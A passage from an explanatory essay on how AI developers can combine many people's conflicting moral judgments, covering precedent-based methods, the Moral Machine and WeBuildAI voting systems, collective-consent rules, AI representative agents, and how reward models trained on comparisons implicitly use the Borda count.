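5. A fixed table converts the answers into a verdict. If there was no harm, the poster is not at fault, and if the harm was intentional, the poster is. Accidental harm leads to "nobody" if the poster showed empathy or apologised, and "everyone" otherwise.

The solver in step 4 has no constraints linking the four questions, so it can settle each one separately, in favour of the side with more weight. The team presents this step as a search for the most coherent account of the conflict, but it amounts to premise-based voting with weighted votes, and the table in step 5 serves as the legal doctrine.

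The system applies the same table to every post, which gives it a rule-like consistency that a contest for upvotes lacks. It also gives a well-argued minority a chance, because a comment with top marks has a weight of 50, the same as 25 comments with the lowest marks combined. However, a language model decides which arguments are good, and the researchers chose the table. A commenter who thinks an apology can make up for intentional harm can't affect the verdict by saying so.

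The team tested the system on 600 posts selected because commenters disagreed sharply. Its verdict differed from the forum's on 372 of them (62%), most often by blaming a poster whom the forum had cleared. The forum's verdict is the label on a single popular comment, and any two ways of summarising the comments are likely to differ often on posts chosen for disagreement. The result shows that the choice of method matters, but not which method is better.

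Three reviewers then judged 50 posts without seeing the forum's verdict or the system's answers to the four questions, and agreed with the system 86% of the time. If the system and the forum differed on 62% of these posts too, the reviewers agreed with the forum on at most 52%. That is the 38% where the system and the forum gave the same verdict, plus the 14% where the reviewers rejected the system's verdict. This is some evidence that the system is closer to the reviewers' views than the top comment is, but a simple count of all the comments might have matched the reviewers just as well. With only 50 posts, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 93%, and Munir and colleagues describe their reviewers as a small and fairly similar group.

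Errors in step 1 carry through to the verdict. People checked GPT-5.1's analyses of 400 comments and accepted 81% of them. In another 7%, the model had confused the poster with someone else in the story.

### Building a collection of precedents

Voting on conditions requires a rule that supplies the conditions. A court can also decide a new case by comparing it with earlier ones, even when nobody has written down a complete rule. A team at the University of Washington proposed in *Case Repositories* to build a collection of such precedents for AI models, and tried out the process on requests for legal advice:

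1. *Seed cases.* The team collected 33 questions, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what its legal strategy should be.
2. *Expert dimensions.* In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of reply suited each question and which facts made a difference. For the game company, these included where it operates, whether children play its games and what data it collects.
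3. *Generated variations.* GPT-4 rewrote a seed case by changing one of these facts. In three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect data but keep it to themselves, or share it with the company.
4. *Public judgment.* Under the proposal, crowd workers rate how appropriate each type of reply is, and how likely it is to harm them or other people who ask the same question. They can also correct or add details to a case.

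The variations help test consistency because they show which differences matter to people. For the limerick, a developer could vary whether the user belongs to the religion, whether the joke is for a friend or for publication, and which religion it is about. If verdicts change with the user's membership but not with the religion, the developer has evidence that a policy should take membership into account but treat religions alike. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people might treat religions differently out of prejudice.

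The experts influence the collection before the public votes, because GPT-4 varies only the facts they mention. The public's ratings will also conflict. The proposal suggests that a case may be a poor precedent if people don't care about the outcome or if it lacks important details. The limerick fits neither description, because people hold firm, conflicting views on it. The developer still needs an aggregation rule to decide which verdict to store with it.

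### Testing precedents against written rules

Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang, who also worked on that proposal, tested how well people and language models decide by precedent. In their method, *Case Law Grounding*, software retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is most similar to the new case. A person or a language model then marks each as a precedent or as not applicable. The precedents' outcomes determine the decision, even if the person would have preferred a different one.

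Chen and Zhang compared this with giving people or the model written guidelines. In three tests, each based on a Reddit forum, the task was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment. In the other two, it was to rate toxicity from 1 to 5 as a particular group would. Both groups had often seen toxic content online, and one had also been a target of it. The researchers recruited 35 users of the forums and 60 crowd workers from the two groups. A decision counted as accurate if it matched what the forum's moderators had done or the group's average rating rounded to a whole number.

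| Test | Gain in accuracy over guidelines, people | Gain, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, people never targeted | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity, people targeted | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Coronavirus forum | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Games forum | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| "Am I the Asshole" forum | 3.3 points (not significant) | 10.6 points (not significant) |

The researchers also asked the human participants for their own "free" verdicts after reviewing the past cases. In the four tests where precedents helped, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on guidelines. Apparently, similar cases improved accuracy only when people followed them. The exception was the "Am I the Asshole" forum, where free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators' tolerance of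 ambiguous comments may explain the difference.

The gains are large, but the human tests were small, and the result for the Coronavirus forum is based on ten comments. Most of the human results would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for five comparisons, though three of the language model's four significant results would be.

The comparison also favors precedents. The past cases came with verdicts from the group whose verdicts the participants had to predict, while both toxicity groups used the same general guidelines. A fairer comparison would test precedents against rules written to fit each group's past verdicts, much like the rules developers have inferred from crowd rankings.

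These tests measure how closely a decision follows the group's established view. Someone who disagrees with the moderators, or whose rating is far from the group's average, has no more influence than under majority vote. The method could serve a minority that has its own collection of precedents, but it would still not account for dissent within that minority.

### Who decides that two cases are similar

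In Chen and Zhang's system, software makes the first selection by comparing embeddings. Similar wording can hide an important difference. A nun's request, "Write a limerick about our habits", is almost the same text as a stranger's request, "Write a limerick about their habits". Requests with different wording can also raise the same issue, such as requests for jokes about a monk's robe and a Sikh's turban.

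Accuracy also depends on how many cases the software retrieves. It levelled off at three or five cases in some groups but kept improving up to ten in another. With very few cases, it was erratic, perhaps because a relevant precedent could easily be left out. The software might then retrieve different precedents for a reworded request and give a different answer, which would fail the middle form of consistency.

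Choosing which retrieved cases apply is harder still. Suppose the collection contains refusals of the cruel joke about clothes and of the teasing joke about believers. Group 2 could dismiss the first as irrelevant because its tone differs from the limerick's, and group 3 could dismiss the second because its target differs. Their disagreement about the verdict then becomes a disagreement about which cases are similar to the limerick.

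Chen and Zhang argue that comparing two cases is more objective than interpreting a broad guideline, and that a record of the chosen precedents lets others see exactly where two people disagree. Such a record would help with the limerick by showing that groups 2 and 3 have different reasons for the same verdict, but the developer would still have to decide which reason to accept. The dimensions in *Case Repositories* could help by specifying which facts are relevant, though listing relevant facts is already a step toward writing a rule.

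### Conflicting and outdated precedents

Cases chosen as precedents may have different verdicts. In a court, this would lead to further argument, but *Case Law Grounding* uses the consensus among the selected cases. This brings back voting, with past verdicts counted as votes. If only the winning verdict is stored with each case, a 60–40 decision counts as much as a unanimous one, and the original minority is outvoted again each time the case is used as a precedent. Storing the vote count with each case would let a developer give close decisions less weight.

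The order in which cases arrive can also determine the policy. List describes *sequential* rules, under which a group votes on each question in turn unless its earlier decisions settle the answer. Such a rule gives three different policies for the three jokes, depending on the order in which the group considers the cases.

| Order of requests | Cruel joke about clothes | Teasing joke about believers | Original limerick |
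|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel joke, joke about believers, limerick | refuse | refuse | refuse, against 60 people |
| Limerick, cruel joke, joke about believers | refuse | allow, against 70 people | allow |
| Limerick, joke about believers, cruel joke | allow, against 70 people | refuse | allow |

In the second row, allowing the limerick and refusing the cruel joke imply that the teasing tone isn't demeaning. The chatbot must then write the joke about believers, although 70 people object. Each policy is consistent, and they differ only because a different user asked first. List warns that a developer who controls the order can choose the result.

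Precedents can also preserve the view of a majority that no longer exists. Suppose that ten years from now, 60 of the 100 people would refuse the limerick. A system relying on old decisions to allow such jokes would keep allowing them, and if it stored its own decisions as new precedents, each one would add support for the old view. This could realistically happen in online communities, whose norms shift as members come and go. Chen and Zhang acknowledge this, but their method still treats past judgments as a reliable source of truth.

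Courts sometimes overrule their own decisions. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* quotes the US Supreme Court's 2022 description of following precedent as a "norm but not an inexorable command". A developer could similarly ask a new group of people about old cases from time to time and retire the verdicts they reject. The model would then treat similar requests differently before and after the change, so the developer has to weigh consistency over time against reflecting what people now think.

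### Coherent labels without human verdicts

A collection of precedents needs labels that fit together, and a language model may be able to supply them. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (June 2026), Mahbub, Pei and Feng tested whether it matters more for labels to be coherent or correct. They put labelled examples in a model's prompt to make it answer as a particular group would, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one party.

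To produce the examples without human verdicts, the method starts with random labels and changes them repeatedly, looking for the set that scores highest on

$$\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples})$$

where *P* is the probability that a base model, one without chatbot training, gives to label $y_i$ for question $x_i$. The score is high when each label is easy to predict from the rest.

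On survey questions from 13 countries, Llama 3.1 70B matched a country's most common answer 63.9% of the time with no examples, 71.7% with examples that had coherent labels, and 71.2% with examples that had the true majority labels. The coherent labels did as well even though 11% to 28% of them were wrong, depending on the country. For American political groups, the scores were 81.9% with coherent labels and 81.0% with true ones. Coherent labels did slightly worse than true ones on tests of preferred reply styles and open-ended political answers.

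The team then scrambled the coherent labels to make them less coherent but equally accurate. Performance fell on all four tests. Mahbub and colleagues report a drop of about eight points on the country questions, but their detailed results show an average drop of 4.7. Either figure suggests that a model learns more from examples that form a pattern.

Coherence here means that the model can predict the labels, which is weaker than having one rule explain them all, because labels that follow a stereotype are also predictable. The method did not significantly improve results for political independents, whose views are harder to infer from one another, or for Nigeria and Russia, and it made results worse for Brazil. One small model did worse with coherent examples than with none on three of the four tests. For Nigeria, people's answers to four questions, chosen because the model's predictions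 for them were uncertain, raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

The survey tests also count only each group's majority answer as correct, so they don't measure disagreement within a group. Because the labels were examples in a prompt, the results don't show that training a model on coherent but partly wrong labels would work as well. In the limerick case, a developer might get a consistent set of verdicts attributed to believers that no actual believer had approved, and errors that fit a pattern would be harder to notice than random ones.

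### Combining rules with cases

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes how American judges use rules and cases together. A judge starts with the written law and looks to precedents to see what it means in practice. If several interpretations fit the precedents equally well, the judge chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy, and gives reasons that guide later judges. The essay proposes that AI developers combine rules and cases in a similar way. It draws on Ronald Dworkin, who emphasised the principles behind past decisions, and Cass Sunstein, who emphasised analogies between cases.

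The argument for combining rules with precedents is that each makes up for a weakness in the other. Rules are vague about borderline cases, and precedents show how people have decided such cases. Precedents can support several rules, and a stated principle gives a reason for preferring one. *Case Repositories* cites Sunstein's use of *reflective equilibrium*, the philosopher John Rawls's term for adjusting principles and judgments about cases until the two agree.

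In the limerick case, this method would give a developer a choice that neither voting nor retrieval offers. The majority's verdicts on the three jokes contradict the agreed rule, but they fit a different one, under which the model would refuse a joke about a religious group if it is plainly cruel or plainly aimed at the believers themselves, and allow mild jokes about clothes. The developer could keep the agreed rule and refuse the limerick, overruling 60 people, or adopt the new rule and keep all three majority verdicts.

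The new rule meets the strong form of consistency, but none of the 100 people held it at the start, and the 40 who want the limerick refused would lose again. Before adopting it, the developer could ask the 100 people about both the rule and new cases that it decides differently from the old rule.

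## Voting with a model of each person: the Moral Machine and a food bank

Asking 100 people about every new request would be slow and expensive. Two systems, presented in 2018 and 2019, instead ask each participant about a few cases, fit a model to that person's answers and have the models vote on every later case. Every participant is represented in the vote, unlike in jury learning, a method from a few years later that also predicts people's verdicts but lets the developer decide who sits on the jury.

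### Choosing for a car with no brakes

The Moral Machine is a website about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. A visitor sees two possible outcomes, such as hitting a wall and killing the passengers or hitting people on a crossing, and picks the one they prefer. Each session has 13 of these dilemmas. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.3 million answers from 1.3 million visitors to build a system that could choose for the car. It has four steps:

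1. *Data collection.* People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. *Learning.* The system fits a model of each person's preferences.
3. *Summarisation.* It combines all these models into one.
4. *Aggregation.* When a new dilemma arises, it uses the summary model to work out how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule.

In step 2, the system describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many women, elderly people or dogs it involves and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Each person *i* gets a list of weights, β_i, with one weight for each number. The weighted sum β_i · *x* is the value that the person typically places on outcome *x*, and every judgment also contains some random noise. The probability that they prefer outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

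$$P(x \succ_i z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the gap between the two values into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of one gives about 84%. The system chooses the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

A car in an emergency has a split second to decide, which is too little time to consult 1.3 million models. Step 3 therefore averages everyone's weights in advance:

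$$\bar\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i$$

On the road, the car only has to pick the outcome with the highest value of β̄ · *x*.

### What the guarantee covers

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule in step 4 hardly matters. If the rankings come from a model like the one above, the option with the highest typical value wins, or ties for first place, under every rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking. Most familiar rules meet these conditions, including the Borda count and choosing the option with the most first places. The system can therefore find an acceptable winner without running an election. They also prove that, for such rankings, removing losing options never changes the winner under the Borda count.

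Both theorems, though, are about the rankings that the *averaged* model generates, not those of the 1.3 million visitors. The averaged model describes a crowd whose members share one set of weights and differ only by chance. A real crowd can be split, and then the voting rule can change the winner. On the limerick, refusal has the most first choices, with 40, but the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, gives the caveated answer 130 points, the full answer 90 and refusal 80. Averaging the weights removes conflicts like this before the vote, so step 3, rather than the vote, determines whose views prevail.

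Noothigattu's team tested how much step 3 loses by comparing the averaged model with a Borda count over a large sample of the individual models. On 3,000 test dilemmas, the two methods picked the same winner 98.2% of the time when there were two possible outcomes and 95.1% when there were ten. This is a good result for a method that replaces 1.3 million models with one, but cases where a minority loses under both methods also count as matches.

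The test also assumes that the individual models are accurate, though each is based on about 14 answers. In a simulation with 20 features and just 20 voters, models built from 30 answers per voter picked the group's true winner only 74.6% of the time. The team expects much of the noise to cancel out with more voters, which is plausible for the average but doesn't make any one person's model accurate.

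### How averaging treats a minority

Suppose people judge jokes by weighing the offence to believers against the enjoyment for the user. The 40 people who would refuse the limerick give offence a weight of 3 and enjoyment a weight of 1. The other 60 do the reverse. The averaged weights are

$$\text{offence: } 0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.8 \qquad \text{enjoyment: } 0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 3 = 2.2$$

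The chatbot now refuses any joke whose offence score is more than 2.2/1.8 ≈ 1.2 times its enjoyment score. The 40 would refuse a joke if its offence were more than a third of its enjoyment, and the 60 only if it were more than three times its enjoyment. If the limerick scores equally on both, the chatbot writes it. If a crueller joke scores twice as high on offence as on enjoyment, the chatbot refuses it, although 60 of the 100 people would allow it.

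This policy is consistent in the strong sense, because one rule explains every outcome. It avoids the List–Pettit impossibility by giving up systematicity, since people's answers about other jokes also affect the result for each joke. The 40 also do better than under a separate majority vote on each joke, where they would lose every dispute. But none of the 100 people holds the rule that the chatbot follows.

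Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how many disputes a minority wins under averaging. They assume two groups, each with identical members, whose lists of weights have the same length when drawn as arrows. They also assume that cases vary evenly in every direction. The share of disputed cases that the minority wins is then

$$\frac{\text{angle between the average and the majority's weights}}{\text{angle between the minority's and the majority's weights}}$$

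For the jokes, this ratio is 20.9°/53.1°, or 39%, just under the minority's 40% share of the population. The result gets worse as the groups move further apart.

| Share of cases on which the groups disagree | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 39% | 18% |
| Half | 37% | 16% |
| Two thirds | 34% | 12% |
| Five sixths | 26% | 6% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

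Averaging is therefore close to proportional for a minority that mostly agrees with everyone else, but it gives little to a minority that disagrees about nearly everything.

The result also depends on the equal-length assumption. In the Moral Machine system, people whose answers follow a clear pattern get larger weights because their answers are less noisy. This gives them more influence on the average, so a minority can gain or lose influence depending on how consistent its members' answers are. If the 40 had weights of 6 and 2 instead of 3 and 1, the chatbot would refuse jokes whose offence was only 0.87 times their enjoyment, including the limerick.

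These figures also hold only if people answer honestly. Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always report weights that bring the average exactly to its own true view. In the joke example, the 60 could do this by giving enjoyment a weight of about 3.07 and offence a weight of −0.75, which counts offending believers in a joke's favour. When both groups report strategically, either no stable outcome exists or the majority wins every dispute. To report strategically, people would need to know roughly how large the groups are and where the average lies. Few visitors to a website would know this, but an organised campaign might.

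One alternative is to take the median of each weight. This removes the incentive to lie in this setting, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Another is to pick one person at random and use their weights for everything. This also removes the incentive to lie, and it is proportional, but it ignores everybody else, and Feffer and colleagues doubt that it suits high-stakes decisions.

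### Sharing out donated food

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that can use it, such as food pantries. Staff called dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day, and often chose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. Sending food to the neediest places would be more equitable but could mean longer drives.

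Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year working with the people involved to build an algorithm that would recommend recipients. The 23 participants came from four groups: donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's own staff. Fifteen of them completed every individual session. The process went as follows:

1. *Features.* From earlier interviews, the researchers chose the facts that people had mentioned most and that had reliable data. These included the distance to the recipient, the poverty rate of its clients and the date of its last donation.
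2. *Comparisons.* Participants chose between pairs of possible recipients, and the system fitted weights to their answers, much as the Moral Machine system does.
3. *Explicit rules.* Participants who wanted more control also scored the features directly and could add exceptions. If this changed their minds, they answered new comparisons.
4. *Choice of model.* Participants saw both of their models, with examples of the decisions each would make, and picked the one that represented them better.
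5. *Voting.* For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings.

The dispatcher sees the highest-scoring organisations, with their average rank in each of the four groups, and can make the final decision. The dispatcher can therefore notice when, for example, volunteers rank the top recommendation low. The Moral Machine's single set of weights would not show this disagreement.

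In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. They trusted the resulting algorithm, thought it was fair and became more sympathetic to the nonprofit's difficulties. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the managers made decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues, several of whom also belong to this team, report that many participants answered up to 100 comparisons and that their models predicted about 90% of their choices.

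The food bank study gives better evidence than the Moral Machine that a model can stand in for a person, because its participants knew the work and checked their own models. But they were a small group of volunteers, all but one of them White. The researchers interviewed them repeatedly, and people who spend a year helping to design something may be inclined to approve of it. Lee and colleagues add that the way they asked about people's beliefs may have influenced the beliefs people reported. The clients who eat the food had no models. The researchers lacked their contact details and thought clients knew too little about how deliveries worked, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

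Keeping the models separate means that a minority's rankings always count towards the result. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count also tends to favour broadly acceptable options over polarising ones, which is why the caveated limerick wins. But its ranking of two options can depend on which other options are available. Suppose half of the models rank five charities A, B, C, D, E and the other half rank them D, E, A, B, C. For each pair of models, one from each half, A beats D by 6 points to 5. If B and C are closed that day, D beats A by 3 to 2, although nobody's view of A or D has changed. The Moral Machine system can't reverse a ranking this way, because its one set of weights gives every option a fixed score.

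### Which options a society should accept

Both systems select a single winner, but a developer might first want to know which options are acceptable at all. In September 2026, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues studied rules for what they call collective consent in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*. Each person ranks the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The rule returns a set of options, which may contain all of them or none.

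They give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people accept it, it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Each reason has its own rule:

- The *majority threshold* accepts whatever at least half of the people find acceptable.
- The *disapproval veto core* lets a group block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and the group is large enough for how badly they all rank it. A group that makes up a share *s* of the population can block an option if its members all prefer more than 1 − *s* of the options to it.
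- The *disapproval Smith set* compares options in pairs, counting both rankings and acceptability. If some options are acceptable to everyone, it returns exactly those.

Suppose each of the 100 people finds only their last choice unacceptable. Under the majority threshold, the caveated answer (acceptable to 100 people) and the full answer (acceptable to 60) pass, and refusal (acceptable to 40) fails. Under the veto core, the 40 can also block the full answer, because they prefer two thirds of the replies to it and the rule requires them to prefer more than 60%. The 60 can block refusal in the same way, so only the caveated answer remains. Even if the 40 objected to it, they couldn't block it, because they prefer only one of the three replies to it.

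The veto core may keep an option that almost everyone finds unacceptable, because objectors who rank it differently can't combine to block it. Dong's team therefore propose an *approval-weighted* version, which compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who accept the option. This version never accepts an option that most people find unacceptable. When everyone else accepts an option, a group of 10 in 100 can block 11% of the options, up from 10% under the original rule, and a group of 40 can block 67%, up from 40%.

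To test minority protection on real data, Dong and colleagues imagined giving everyone a budget to spend on vetoes. For each option, they found the smallest budget that would let some group block it. If that budget is below the standard one, accepting the option fails the test. The table shows how many votes produced at least one failure.

| Rule | AI replies (319 votes) | Kidney recipients (60) | Moral Machine policies (60) |
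|---|---|---|---|
| Majority threshold | 50 | 37 | 0 |
| Average value above average standard | 12 | 27 | 0 |
| Veto core, either version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule in the second row accepts an option if the average value people give it is higher than the average value they require. The zeros in the last row are guaranteed because the test defines failure by the veto core's own standard. The informative result is the one for AI replies. In 50 of 319 votes, or about one in six, a majority accepted a reply that a cohesive minority had grounds to veto. These votes come from CoVal, a dataset in which people ranked four replies to an ethical prompt and could mark any as unacceptable.

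In 52 of the 319 CoVal votes and all of the kidney and Moral Machine votes, the original veto core accepted an option that fewer than half the people approved of, which the approval-weighted version never did. In 175 of the CoVal votes, at least one reply was acceptable to everybody, which suggests that a developer can often avoid overruling anyone by looking for a better reply.

The Moral Machine column is weaker evidence. Its "voters" are 137 countries, each with one set of weights fitted to all its visitors, so the vote doesn't represent disagreement within a country. The options are also randomly generated, as are the kidney recipients. But each Moral Machine option is a whole policy, a set of weights that would decide every dilemma. Accepting or rejecting whole policies can't produce contradictory verdicts on separate cases, whereas the CoVal votes can because they judge one prompt at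 a time.

### Representatives that argue

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, from November 2026, tests AI representatives that can explain their positions and respond to arguments, which a list of weights can't do. Each AI agent interviews a person and then argues on their behalf in a discussion with other people's agents, while another AI system drafts and revises the group's policy.

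In the main experiment, 746 people in the United States each took part in three processes on different topics in AI safety. The goal of each process was to divide a budget among four priorities.

- In *direct discussion*, the person debated with four AI agents playing other people.
- With *pluralistic agents*, an agent interviewed the person and spoke for them.
- With a *single AI*, one model interviewed the person and wrote the policy without any debate.

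On a scale from 1 to 10, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for agents and 6.1 for the single AI. The researchers report that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% corresponds to a questionnaire that participants completed after each process. By the same calculation, the figure would be about 58% for their side-by-side ratings of the three processes and 40% for ratings they gave during each process. Participants in the direct discussion were also talking to machines. When the researchers asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among humans, participants split evenly.

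Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one "felt like my agent was steamrolled". The risk to minorities is clearer in 5,947 simulated discussions, where the researchers measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of one of the other four models. A person's say therefore depends partly on how well they instruct their agent and which company's model they use. Among the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

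Speaking order affects the result, so the same people could get different policies, which would fail the middle form of consistency. The agents also agreed too readily when the task allowed it. In 1,000 earlier simulations where they drafted rules in words, every discussion ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets to force a conflict. With the limerick, such agents might quickly agree to "respect all faiths while valuing humour", which wouldn't settle whether the chatbot should write it.

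### Whether popular preferences show what is right

Even if every model predicted its person perfectly, a vote would show only what people prefer, and they may prefer something wrong. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) raises this problem for the Moral Machine. Edmond Awad, one of its creators, said its purpose was to describe people's choices, yet he and others later used those choices to automate decisions. The paper asks how anyone would know that the system's decision is moral. A 98% match with the crowd doesn't show that it is. The website's characters differ in sex, age, fitness and profession, so if most visitors would rather save an athlete than someone overweight, the car will learn to do the same.

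Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have argued for centuries without agreeing on the right principles, and the car has to do something. This shows that the car needs a procedure, but not that it should be a vote. A lottery or a fixed rule, such as always staying in lane, would also produce a decision.

The vote is also intended as a last resort, to be used only when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it. Developers could add ethical principles over time, and the vote would decide only the cases those principles didn't settle. For example, a principle that sex must not count would remove sex from the weights. These limits make the method much less dangerous, but somebody still has to choose the principles, and a principle that protects a minority would have to come from outside the vote.

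Another defence, which they quote from earlier work, is that individual moral mistakes cancel out in a large group. This is Condorcet's argument again, and it fails when most people share the same prejudice.

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee and colleagues offer a different defence, that people should help shape the algorithms that govern their communities because participation makes the result more legitimate and people know their own needs best. This argument doesn't require the majority to be right about morality. It is more convincing for the food service, where most participants live with the results, than for the Moral Machine, where visitors decide what happens to pedestrians who had no vote. It also counts against leaving out the clients who eat the food.

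## Reward models trained on human comparisons: a hidden vote count

Many developers never choose a voting rule, but training a reward model on comparisons still combines the annotators' votes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the link to the Borda count mentioned in the first section. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo, a mathematician who studied tournament scoring in the 1920s.

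### Why the rewards follow the Borda count

Take a single request, and let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of people who prefer reply *y* to reply *z*. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this share as $\sigma(r_y - r_z)$, where $r_y$ and $r_z$ are the two rewards and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Training looks for the rewards that minimise the loss

$$L = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\, \ln \sigma(r_y - r_z)$$

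The proof assumes that the developer knows how people split on every pair of replies and can give each reply any reward at all.

1. At the minimum, a tiny change in one reply's reward leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $r_y$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma(r_y - r_z) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

2. The right-hand side is the Borda score of *y*, the number of other replies that a random person ranks below it on average.
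3. Add one half to both sides, as if *y* had tied with itself. The left-hand side becomes $f(r_y)$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r_z)$ is the same function for every reply.
4. Since *f* always rises with *t*, a reply with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

For the limerick, the fitted rewards are about 0.69 for the caveated answer, 0.14 for the full answer and 0 for refusal. These rewards predict that 63% of people prefer the caveated answer to the full one and 67% prefer it to refusal. The true figures are 70% and 60%, but both pairs add up to 130%, as step 1 requires.

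If the chatbot was equally likely to give each reply before training, then with β = 3 it gives the caveated answer about 76% of the time, the full answer 15% and a refusal 10%.

### How majority labels change the winner

If a developer settles each comparison by majority vote before training, every share becomes 0 or 1, and the sum in step 2 counts how many other replies *y* beats. Halpern and colleagues identify this as Copeland's rule, which ranks options by their head-to-head wins. (The developer also needs a small penalty on large rewards, because otherwise the gaps between them would grow without limit.)

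Both rules select the caveated answer for the limerick. They select different answers for another group of 100 people, of whom 60 rank the replies full, caveated, refuse and 40 rank them caveated, refuse, full.

| Reply | Original 100: Borda points | Original 100: head-to-head wins | Two camps: Borda points | Two camps: head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveated | 130 | 2 | 140 | 1 |
| Full | 90 | 1 | 120 | 2 |
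| Refuse | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

In the two-camp case, a reward model trained on everyone's individual choices favours the caveated answer, although 60 people prefer the full one to anything else. Replacing those choices with majority labels looks like routine data cleaning, but it makes the model favour the full answer. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of preferences, with five people choosing a colour, to argue that the Borda result is counterintuitive.

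### What Borda counting does to minorities

In the two-camp case, Borda counting gives the 40 their first choice and the 60 their second. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it depends on refusal being among the candidate replies. If annotators had compared only the other two replies, the full answer would have won 60–40.

The majority can also win by voting tactically. If 21 of the 60 falsely say they prefer refusal to the caveated answer, the caveated answer drops to 119 points and the full answer wins with 120. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport like this. Paid annotators who see random pairs would find this hard to organise, but a group of users rating answers with thumbs-up buttons might not.

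A minority does worst when few people care about something but they care a great deal, because the Borda count reflects how many people prefer each reply, but not how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan's team imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college. Its customers are mostly well off, so most feedback favours other content over information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

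Borda counting favours broadly acceptable replies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason chatbots can seem like "the safe average", even without deliberate safety training. A reply that a tenth of people love and the rest dislike will score badly, so people with unusual tastes lose out.

### Extra replies can change the result

A language model can produce many versions of the same answer. Suppose that, in the two-camp case, it writes three more versions of the caveated answer, and people split evenly between the versions. The full answer now wins by 300 points to 290, even though nobody has changed their mind, because it beats each extra version 60–40 while the original caveated answer only ties with them.

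Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who weight each reply by how much of the space of possible replies lies closer to it than to any other candidate. In the example, the four caveated versions would share the weight of one reply, and the caveated answer would win again. The guarantee holds if people's preferences change gradually as replies become less alike. The developer also has to choose a measure of similarity, which is difficult. A measure based on wording might treat the full and caveated answers as near-copies because they differ by only one note, even though people disagree about that note.

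Even without duplicates, the result depends on which replies annotators see. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the fitted rewards change with the mix of pairs in the data. In the two-camp case, if the full and caveated answers are equally common, the caveated answer wins only when refusals make up more than a fifth of the candidates. A developer who tests two wordings of the same request and happens to sample more refusals for one of them could therefore train opposite preferences for the two, which would fail the middle form of consistency.

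### How a unanimous preference can lose

The Borda theorem assumes that each reply can have its own reward. A real reward model must also score replies that no annotator has seen, so it uses one set of parameters for all replies. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) began the study of which basic voting principles still hold under this constraint. It found that a reward model can reverse a preference that every annotator shares.

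For example, suppose a reward model gives a fixed number of points for each joke in a reply and for each unit of clarity. In 1,000 cases, annotators compare three replies like these.

| Reply | Jokes | Clarity | Best-fitting reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 0.54 |

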